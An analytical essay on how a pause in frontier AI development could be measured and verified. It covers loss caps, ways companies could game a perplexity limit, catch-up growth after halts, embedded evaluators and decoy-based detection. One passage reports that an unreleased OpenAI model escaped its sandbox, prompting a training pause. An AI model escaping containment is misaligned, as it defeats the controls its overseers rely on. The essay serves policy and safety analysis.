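Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Kaplan replied four days later by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

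The main problem with loss as a measure is that it doesn't reflect the effects of post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica also reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

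Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. It covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 index points a year, about half the 13.3-point yearly gain of the best downloadable models. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. But Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to those companies, especially once a cap gave them a stronger reason to improve post-training.

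A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, so it would comply with any limit. Auditors would catch this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

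Companies are hard to compare even when none of them is trying to mislead. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily solve this by testing all the companies' models on the same texts. Ivanov corrected for the differences in tokenization.

Loss would have been a very misleading measure of progress in the years after the 2023 letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Over the same period, post-training made OpenAI's models far more capable.

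### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public releases are the easiest evidence to observe, but the weakest evidence of whether a pause is working. In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic held models far more powerful than those they had released. OpenAI's own graph of loss includes an unreleased model. If a pause made companies withhold such models, releases would stop while the companies kept using the models to help build their successors.

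Companies can keep releasing models during a real pause, because testing and improving a model takes months after pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, a few months after it had reportedly paused its most advanced training, so a count of releases would not have shown that pause.

### A six-month halt and what follows

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, and every company halts development for six months. The index stays flat during the halt and ends it 7 points below trend. When work resumes, the index rises by 21 points a year, which is 7 more than the trend, so it closes the gap in a year. Eighteen months after the halt began, the index is where it would have been without the halt, so there is no lasting delay.

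Growth may well be faster after a halt, because researchers can keep having ideas while they are forbidden to use them. Larsen and colleagues call this store of unused progress an *overhang*. Once the limit ends, a company can apply several improvements at once and get back close to the old trend. Thieves or leakers may also pass the ideas to competitors during the halt.

A halt with no lasting delay could still be worthwhile. In the example, the index has gained 7 points after ten months instead of six, and 14 points after fourteen months instead of twelve. If the models became dangerous at a gain of 7 points, the halt gave people four more months to prepare. If the models became dangerous only at a gain of 21 points, the halt gave people no extra time, though they would have had its six months to study weaker models undisturbed.

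The result depends heavily on the assumed trend. Suppose progress had already sped up before the halt, so that the index would have risen by 28 points a year without it. The halt then leaves the index 14 points behind. Growth of 21 points a year afterwards is no longer fast enough to catch up, and a year later the gap has widened to 21 points. A third possibility is that, without the halt, the index would have risen at 14 points a year over the halt period and 21 points a year afterwards. The faster growth would then have come anyway, and the 7-point gap left by the halt never closes.

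| Growth without the halt | Gap at the end of the halt | Gap a year later | Delay a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 a year throughout | 7 points | None | None |
| 14 a year, then 21 | 7 points | 7 points | 4 months |
| 28 a year throughout | 14 points | 21 points | 9 months |

The observed scores are the same in all three rows, flat for six months and then rising by 21 a year, so no one can tell from them which row is right.

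### How fast AI was progressing in 2026

The choice between these baselines changes the estimated effect of a pause. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, examined the figures that OpenAI had published for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. A six-month freeze would therefore have prevented a fall of 0.011 on the older trend and 0.078 on the newer one.

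Loss is not an index of capability, so this does not mean that capability was growing seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since offered a tentative explanation for why two capability indices show no similar break, which is that models differ in how well they use long outputs. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) cites a trend of 29 points a year from METR's graph of an index for Anthropic's own models, including unreleased ones. Ivanov quotes an Epoch AI figure of 16.6 for the industry's best public scores. A baseline of 28 is therefore possible for one company but high for the industry.

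The shape of OpenAI's graph might also be partly an artefact of measuring loss on a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this, but Mowshowitz himself doubts that it explains the acceleration. Ivanov found that using ordinary web text instead of code made little difference for downloadable models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat. If it is right, OpenAI's graph is the nearest thing there is to a real example of catch-up growth. The cause was a technical failure and not a rule, but the line was nearly flat and then very steep, much as Larsen and colleagues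 expect after a cap. It would also be a mistake to treat such a burst as the normal trend, because any pause that began during it would then seem to have prevented more progress than it really did.

### The delays of 2026 and other explanations

Two companies said in 2026 that they had held back their own training, and both cases are hard to judge. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment where the company was running it. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described the company as still considering whether to slow down. According to the post of 30 November, the pause began in September. There may have been two pauses, or one that grew stricter. An evaluator can't measure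 the effect of a pause without knowing when it started.

OpenAI says its pause came "at a real competitive cost", but the company was also short of computing power at the time. Siddiqui reports that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan to save capacity for existing ones. Some of the training might have had to wait for chips even without the pause.

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. If the index rises by 14 points a year, six weeks of progress amounts to 1.6 points, which is less than the margin of error for a single model. Even at 28 points a year, it amounts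 to only 3.2 points. The delay may be real and useful, but it will not be detectable in the index.

Several other things could slow AI progress during a pause and make it look more effective than it was, or hide progress that continued.

| Other explanation | Why it would look like a pause | What could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Falling investment | Companies start fewer large training runs | Budgets and chip orders from before the pause |
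| Shortage of chips or power | Training waits while customers use the chips | Whether the pause left chips idle |
| Technical plateau | Models stop improving although companies keep trying | Records of failed training runs |
| Work moving abroad | Progress slows only in the countries that paused | Scores of foreign models |
| Work moving in-house | Releases stop but research continues | Outside tests of unreleased models |

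If rivals keep working, a pause can delay the frontier by no more than the pausing companies' lead. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses alone for six. The rival catches up after three months and then passes it, so the pause delays the frontier by only three months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause by the leader could therefore delay the frontier by the full six weeks. A two-year pause by every American company probably could not delay it by more than a year, unless Chinese companies slowed down too.

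### Checking that a halt is real

To counter secrecy, Amodei proposes *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents and check whether the company kept its commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and has begun working with such evaluators.

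METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far such access goes at present. METR saw a great deal of private information while studying how much AI was speeding up research at the company. But Anthropic could remove any non-public material from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. Much of that evidence was ambiguous even to the people who saw it.

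Verifying a halt might be easier. A company either has or hasn't started a forbidden training run, and an evaluator could publish the answer without revealing any methods. The largest runs are also hard to hide from employees because they use enormous numbers of chips and, according to outside estimates that gw mentions, last three or four months. Employees who disagree with a secret run could tell a journalist.

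Smaller projects are much harder to monitor. A researcher can test a new training method on a few chips, and further post-training of an old model may look like routine maintenance. Yet Larsen and colleagues argue that a limit on finished models should come with a limit on research into better algorithms, because otherwise unused ideas will accumulate and let developers catch up quickly. The restrictions that would do most to make a delay last would therefore be the hardest for outsiders to verify.

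Evaluators could measure their chance of detecting a violation instead of guessing it. Seismologists test their instruments on mining blasts. In the same way, a company's security team could stage decoys, such as training runs disguised as customer traffic, without telling the evaluators when. If the evaluators found 10 of 12 decoys, they would have some basis for estimating a detection probability of about 80 per cent. That estimate would be too high if a company that wanted to cheat hid its work better than its decoys.

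Even verifying that countries were observing a pause would be difficult. Amodei lists verification among the serious challenges of any agreement with authoritarian governments. Such governments could pass off training as ordinary computing, much as the Soviet Union disguised its biological weapons programme.

### An evaluation plan fixed in advance

After a pause, its supporters and opponents could each choose the measure and baseline that suited them. They can avoid much of this by publishing a plan for judging the pause before it begins.

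| What to settle before the pause | A possible choice |
|---|---|
| Outcome | One named version of a capability index, plus loss on shared texts that companies have not seen |
| Purpose | A safety result that laboratories should achieve in the time gained |
| Forecasts | Scores that independent forecasters expect with and without a pause |
| Comparison group | Companies outside the agreement, with their earlier trends |
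| Detection | The share of decoys that evaluators find |
| Follow-up | Tests at the end of the pause and every six months for two years |

If every company joins a pause, no company is left for comparison, so the evaluation depends mostly on forecasts of what would have happened without it. Forecasters could choose the method that would have best predicted past progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) similarly fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted data it had not used. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On Epoch AI's own index, the pace rose by 90 per cent in April 2024, so an evaluator who extended the older trend would have underestimated the effect of a pause that began that spring by almost half.

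Forecasts that depend on whether a pause happens can mislead because companies are more likely to pause after an alarming jump in capability. A forecaster asked to imagine a year without a pause may therefore imagine one with slower progress. It would be better to ask forecasters, after the pause has been agreed but before it starts, what would happen if the companies cancelled it at the last minute.

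The tests can miss a real halt if they are run too late. Suppose forecasters expect the index to rise by 7 points in six months without a pause, and are fairly sure the rise will be between 4 and 10. If the index does not rise at all, either the pause or one of the confounders has almost certainly had an effect. Over a full year without a pause, they might expect a rise of 14 points, with a range from 9 to 19. If companies halt for six months and then progress at a rate of 21 points a year, the index will rise by 10.5 points over the year. That is within the forecast range, so an evaluator who looked only after a year could not tell the halt from ordinary slow progress.

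If only some companies pause, an evaluator can run a difference-in-differences study, but the companies that keep working are a poor comparison group because they may hire the paused companies' staff or take their customers. Their trends also change for unrelated reasons. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If OpenAI had paused just before Anthropic sped up, an evaluator who used Anthropic as the comparison would have blamed the pause for a gap that Anthropic's speed-up had caused.

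Whether a pause achieved its purpose needs a separate test, because a laboratory could stop training for six months and learn nothing about safety. Pachocki's condition, a better way to monitor models, is a good example of a result outsiders could check. A pause that ended with such a method would have achieved something even if capability returned to its earlier trend a year later.

### Whether past restraints are good precedents

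Amodei has become much more willing to slow AI down but still calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a slowdown in one country cannot be enough.

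People who hope for a pause can point to the lists of abandoned technologies, though few of those technologies had anything like the commercial demand that AI has. The American limits on stem cell funding are better evidence, because they slowed for a time a field that scientists were eager to pursue. AI may be easier to restrain than embryology in one respect, since frontier training depends on a few companies and very large numbers of specialised chips, while a small laboratory can culture an embryo.

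Sceptics can reply that American stem cell research later recovered, and that the Soviet Union, which wanted biological weapons, broke the ban on them. Voluntary restraint by AI companies also shares a weakness that Downs and colleagues found in treaties, because a company can choose limits that hardly affect it. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too short. Over six generations of models, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

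Nuclear testing may be the closest precedent, because governments wanted to test and knew how to, and their rivals could detect most explosions without relying on anyone's word. An AI agreement would need a comparable way to detect violations, and embedded evaluators are so far only a beginning. The nuclear powers could also use computer simulation instead of testing. Under a cap on pretraining loss, companies could similarly turn to reinforcement learning, which Ivanov estimates might sustain about half of their progress.
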